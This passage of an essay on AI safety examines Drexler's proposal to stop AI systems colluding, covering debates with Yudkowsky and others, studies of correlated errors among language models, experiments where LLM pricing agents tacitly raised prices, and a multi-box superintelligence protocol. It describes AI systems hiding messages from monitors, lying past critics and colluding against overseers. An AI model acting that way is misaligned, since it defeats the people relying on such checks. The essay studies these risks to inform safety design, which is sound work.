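The essay also argues that even if people supervise the channels, AI systems might hide messages in ordinary text, in phrasing too subtle for a human to notice. If developers set another system to look for such messages, the first one it finds might be a persuasive argument for changing sides. The essay adds that better reasoners become more alike, because for any situation and goal there is a best way to decide, so superintelligences could predict one another without talking. This last step is doubtful, because two excellent chess programs may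 agree on most moves but reach them by quite different calculations, and a system cannot tell whether another will keep a bargain just because they agree about facts.

### Drexler's replies

Drexler told Yudkowsky that the objection was not relevant to the proposal, because it concerned smart entities in general and left its assumptions unstated. He gives a more substantial answer in the post's fourth footnote, where he considers a worst case in which systems with general superintelligence infer a great deal about the world from very little, work out that others like themselves exist, and adopt a decision theory that leads them to collude. Drexler argues that such systems would also infer that systems *unlike* themselves exist, with specialised abilities, different knowledge and adversarial roles as judges and competitors. In his view, they would correctly conclude that deceptive collusion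 is risky or infeasible.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that intelligence only helps conspirators find allies. But it works only if the unlike systems exist. If every critic shares the proposer's training history and aims, an equally perceptive proposer will infer that too and conclude that it is safe to lie. The footnote also relies on the proposer knowing about its critics, while condition B6 relies on ignorance. Knowing nothing of the critics would prevent a system from coordinating with them, but it would also prevent them from deterring it.

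Drexler also repeated that a system can perform tasks at a superintelligent level without being a mind that makes bargains. He quoted a passage saying that training language models to predict text does not encourage power-seeking in the way that rewarding whole courses of action does. That reasoning does not cover a model that developers go on to train with rewards for completing long tasks, which is the kind of model in Christiano's argument. A commenter added that a pure predictor could still be dangerous without colluding, for example by answering a request for the code of a superintelligence.

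davidad takes a position between Drexler and Yudkowsky. He accepts Drexler's case only for large, carefully designed ensembles. For an unconstrained game between two players, such as debate, he sides with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems become more superintelligent. The market experiments, in which pairs colluded more than larger groups, point the same way. Christiano's argument about training gives more hope for debate, provided that developers reward each debater only for winning the debate in front of it.

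### Would systems that don't collude be useful enough?

Yudkowsky was willing to believe that developers could keep relatively weak AGI systems from cooperating, but he asked how anyone would use them to stop a stronger system from destroying the world six months later. In his list, he argued that a system too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to prevent this.

Drexler called this the key question. He answered that systems Yudkowsky would call weak could still excel at engineering design, strategic planning and red-team exercises if each task had limited time and resources. People could use these systems to develop and deploy the physical basis for a world that is hard to attack. The defenders would move first, could gather very large resources in advance, and could restrict what later adversaries obtained, so whatever stronger AI systems then planned would have limited effect.

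One commenter agreed that such systems would be powerful enough but doubted that careful developers could build them in time. He guessed that building them would take at least a hundred times the resources going into general, integrated systems, and that less careful researchers would finish first. Christiano was more hopeful in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He argued that no single act has to remove the danger, because AI systems can reduce it gradually by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up opportunities that a hostile system would otherwise exploit to grow.

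Yudkowsky also objected that Drexler's arrangement would teach AI systems to think about minds, adversaries and deception, since they would have to detect each other's deceptions. To build advanced nanotechnology, he would rather use a single system that thinks only about nanotechnology, with an alarm that goes off if it begins to reason about minds. If the alarm went off, the developers would know that their safety assumptions had failed and that they should stop the research. He expected this plan to fail too, but thought it much safer than a group of AI systems monitoring one another.

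The drawback he describes depends on the task. A critic can check an engineering calculation for errors without modelling the system that produced it, so some of Drexler's design work could use critics that know little about deception. His war games need systems that know more, because planning hostile strategies, or looking for ways to thwart them, requires reasoning about what an opponent will do and how it might deceive.

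## Can real AI systems meet the conditions?

### Copies of one model

The cheapest way to get twenty AI components is to run one model twenty times. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that software is easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the vast cost of training over millions of running copies. But copies have the same training history and presumably the same aims, so a set of them fails Drexler's diversity condition (B3) outright.

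A commenter on Drexler's post thought copy-collusion was reasonably likely, meaning that copies of one model would side with each other against the user. Copies have no reason to betray each other if each one expects the others to choose as it does. The commenter would have felt much better if developers could train a model to treat its copy as a separate agent, but didn't know of a way to do that.

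Drexler replied that copies always "collude" in a trivial sense, because they give the same answer, true or false, to the same input. He accepted that they might also support each other's deceptions when their inputs differ. For some purposes, he said, designers must therefore count several copies as a single source of information, so that approval from ten copies counts as one approval. He thought limits on communication would still help, because copies share what they learned in training but not what one of them has learned since. If a proposer invents a false test result, its copies need some way to find out what the result was before they can support it, though copies that see the same problem might well invent the same one.

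He added that many roles, such as designer and tester or actor and auditor, call for systems that are not copies of each other. People who hope to solve alignment for a single system often expect to trust one copy, or a system made only of copies. He considered such trust strictly riskier than anything he had suggested.

Builders who follow this advice need several models that really differ. In 2023, LessWrong users discussed whether the industry was producing them, under the post "Updating Drexler's CAIS model". In the part of that discussion titled *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, one participant wrote that AI could have become a modular world of services, but that three big laboratories had instead built three big models. The post's author agreed that ChatGPT's instances are all copies and that this counts significantly against Drexler's model, but did not agree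 that it showed a trend towards a single huge system.

Models are no longer scarce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) mentions a public leaderboard with more than 2,000 of them. Even so, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) notes that developers now divide tasks among many instances of the same model and assign models to criticise one another. The paper warns that a reviewer with the same weaknesses as the system it reviews adds no further protection.

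### Do different models make different mistakes?

A critic that misses an error because it would have made the same one is not colluding, since it has no intent to deceive and hasn't coordinated with anyone. But shared errors weaken the same safeguard as collusion, because the user hears no objection in either case. A deceptive proposer might not need other systems to collude with it if it could tell a lie that none of its critics would detect.

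Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. Buying from two companies does not guarantee two different models. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

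Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. The measure, CAPA, therefore compares the agreement observed between two models with the agreement expected by chance from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

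κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Suppose two models are each right on 60% of questions with four options. If their answers were unrelated, both would be right on 36% of questions and pick the same wrong option on about 5%, so the expected agreement is 41%. If they agree on 70%, κ is about 0.49. A κ of 0 means that they agree no more often than expected from their accuracy alone. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that choose the same option do not count as agreeing completely if one is confident and the other is nearly guessing.

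Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. The researchers also gave nine models the written answers of 39 models to mark without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves (an average correlation of 0.84), and some of this favouritism remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). These results are correlations, and the similarity scores come only from multiple-choice questions.

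The pattern has continued in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, if two judges each err on 8% of items, one will be wrong on about 60% of the items the other gets wrong, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

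Under a standard formula, the votes of *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to a panel from seven model families that judged whether one sentence follows from another.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
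| Five smaller open models, each with two kinds of prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Those six and five smaller open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

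As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so adding similar judges to Kohli's panel could never raise it above about 2.6. But the formula describes votes, whereas Drexler wants any single critic to be able to expose a lie. Kohli's counts allow a rough test of that. On 1,000 items, all nine models were right 290 times and all gave the same wrong answer 29 times. The average model was wrong on about 325 items. If it had been the proposer and the other eight its critics, about 9% of its errors would have drawn no objection, and at least one critic would have disagreed with the other 91%. That is encouraging for Drexler, but at least one critic would also have disagreed with about 57% of its correct answers. Users would have to investigate most of what they were told, so accusations that people can check matter as much with real models as in the invented example of ten critics.

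These judges were classifying sentences and had not been trained to find faults in a proposal. That training might make critics more sensitive or more selective, but it would not necessarily remove blind spots that come from what the models have in common.

### Ways to get more variety

Drexler accepted the commenter's point that language models learn from much of the same text, but answered that ignorance of circumstances (B6) is only one of six mechanisms and would not contribute in those cases. Shared training text may do more damage than Drexler's reply suggests, because it could also give the critics the same blind spots and so weaken B3. Neither Goel and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues identified the cause of the growing similarity.

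Vladimir Nesov suggested in a comment on the post that one model could supply very different components if prompted to play different roles. Drexler called this an important idea. Hossain and colleagues had five models judge responses both by choosing between them directly and by rating each before comparing. On one dataset, judges built from the same model shared somewhat fewer errors than judges built from different models, but on another they shared more. Changing the prompt can therefore change which mistakes a model makes, but not reliably. Prompting also leaves the trained model unchanged, so a hidden aim acquired in training could persist in every role.

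Mixing strong and weak models worked better. The errors of leading commercial models and smaller open ones had a correlation of only 0.07, so adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges in the table. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, though. They may be useful critics where errors are easier to spot than to avoid, but less useful where judging an answer takes as much ability as producing it.

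Tieman and Markou offer builders a way to measure how much existing models differ before choosing among them. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran a compression program on pairs of responses. If two responses share patterns, the program can store them in less space together than separately. The researchers then adjusted for how often each character occurs, so that the measure reflected the order of the text. Models that differed more on this measure shared fewer failures on ten separate sets of questions. Excess agreement on wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is chance, fell from 0.167 among the most similar fifth of pairs to 0.086 among the most different fifth. Even the most different pairs still failed together more often than chance predicts.

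The commenter's last doubt was that one large model might do better than a combination of smaller ones, which would give builders less reason to use several. Drexler accepted that some tasks need large components. His conditions allow them, so a builder can combine several large models. But combining them by majority vote may not improve the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

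At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. An arrangement that can use a lone dissenter's answer therefore has far more to gain than one that counts votes, as Drexler's second condition (B2) implies, but the user still has to work out which dissenter is right.

### Do AI systems collude in experiments?

Economists have repeated their laboratory market experiments with language models as the sellers. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two AI agents set prices for competing firms over many rounds. After every round, each agent saw both prices and the demand for its own product. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-term profit but did not mention collusion or say that the rival was a computer program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

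Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. With one version of the instructions, profits came close to what a single monopolist controlling both firms would earn. Another version, which mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, led to lower prices that were still above the competitive level. The agents' written reasoning often included concerns about price wars. To test whether these concerns affected the agents' behaviour, the researchers reset a session to an earlier point and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the main results also held with the newer GPT-5.2 and when the firms used different kinds of pricing agent.

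The main experiment clearly had three of the conditions that favour collusion: few actors (A1), similar actors (A3), and repeated decisions with visible actions (A5). Free communication (A4) and shared knowledge of the circumstances (A6) were largely absent, and either seller could have spoiled the collusion by undercutting, as B2 requires. The limits on communication and knowledge did not stop two similar agents from colluding when they met repeatedly and could see each other's prices.

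*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Drexler's claims about number and diversity more directly. The agents ran mainly on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. "Patient" agents were instructed to maximise long-term profit, while "short-sighted" agents cared only about the near term. One experiment paired a patient agent with a rival that used Q-learning, a simpler method that learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards.

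| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% or 8%, depending on whether the program kept learning |
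| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Adding more agents eventually prevented collusion, as it did among human sellers who did not communicate, although three agents reached higher prices than two. The short-sighted agents fit Drexler's hope for single decisions (B5), but they were short-sighted because they were instructed to be. A system with its own aims might be less so.

Collusion fell when the models had different goals, information or methods. It hardly changed when they differed in size, and the larger model led while the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which varies the number of firms and the mix of models in the market Fish and colleagues used, also concludes that mixing models does not reliably disrupt collusion. Condition B3 covers both different histories and opposed objectives, and these results suggest that objectives deserve more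 attention from designers. Two models from different companies, both told to maximise profit, still have the same reason to keep prices high.

The agents in these markets were also doing what their users had asked, since higher prices brought more profit, and the people they harmed were customers. The experiments show that language models can coordinate without exchanging messages, but they don't show models acting against their users. None of the experiments included a proposer and critics assigned to expose its lies, so they didn't test the arrangement Drexler recommends.

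### Keeping systems apart

The commenter also doubted that anyone could limit communication among models that work over the internet, where most of the economic value is. Drexler answered that flawed security might defeat one of his mechanisms on some channels. That would leave the other five mechanisms, but his argument assumes that developers can control what information reaches each system.

That control could fail without the developer noticing, and a single security flaw could disable three of the six mechanisms at once. Suppose a developer tries to isolate a thousand agents, but a software flaw lets them exchange messages. Information is then no longer limited to a few planned channels (B4). The agents can also tell one another what they are doing, which removes the limit on visibility (B5), and pool what they know about their situation, which removes the ignorance that B6 relies on.

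Having many agents (B1) would give little protection if half of them could carry out a harmful plan and the rest could not stop it or raise the alarm (B2). Talking can also keep a group colluding even when any one member could spoil the arrangement, as it did with groups of eight human sellers.

### Later uses of the idea

Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as one of three ways groups of AI systems can fail. The other two are miscoordination, when systems with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict, when systems with different goals fail to work together. They cite Drexler's 2019 report as one of a growing number of safety proposals that rely on several systems, and list collusion within such schemes among the problems for safety research. They also cite his 2022 work to support a warning that groups of agents could collude to develop dangerous abilities or goals that no member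 has alone, although Drexler's main point that year was more hopeful.

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design. Several very different superintelligences would be kept in separate "boxes", with no direct contact with one another or with people. Each could modify itself, with the others' approval, until it believed it was aligned, and then submit a proof of its alignment. The others would judge the proof without seeing one another's verdicts, and would gain or lose reputation according to whether their judgments were correct. A system could leave its box only if it had a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems had accepted its proof.

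No human checks the proofs, so the protocol decides which judgments are correct by taking the majority view of the largest group of systems that consistently agree. Negozio compares this to a teacher whose students blame a flat tyre for missing an exam. The teacher separates them and asks each one which tyre it was. Liars who can't confer will give different answers, while honest students will agree.

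The protocol uses diversity and limited communication much as Drexler does, but it gives up two of his other safeguards, keeping people in charge of decisions and letting a single objection expose a lie. In the protocol, a consistent majority can overrule a truthful critic. An optional extra stage partly restores the second safeguard. Several separate groups each produce a candidate for release, and the candidates inspect one another's records, so one aligned candidate could block the rest.

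Negozio assumes that developers already know how to build secure boxes and superintelligences that differ significantly from one another. He also assumes that the systems want to be released and that the opinions of highly intelligent agents converge on the truth. His treatment of hidden messages is weak. The protocol terminates any system caught sending one, and he argues that if nobody detects a message, nobody has received it. But a system could read a message and choose not to report it, despite the large reward in reputation for reporting it.

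The flat-tyre test works because students who invent an answer have no particular reason to pick the same tyre. Today's language models often pick the same wrong answer without communicating. If superintelligences share blind spots, as these models do, the largest group that agrees could be wrong, and the protocol would lower the reputation of any system that noticed the error.
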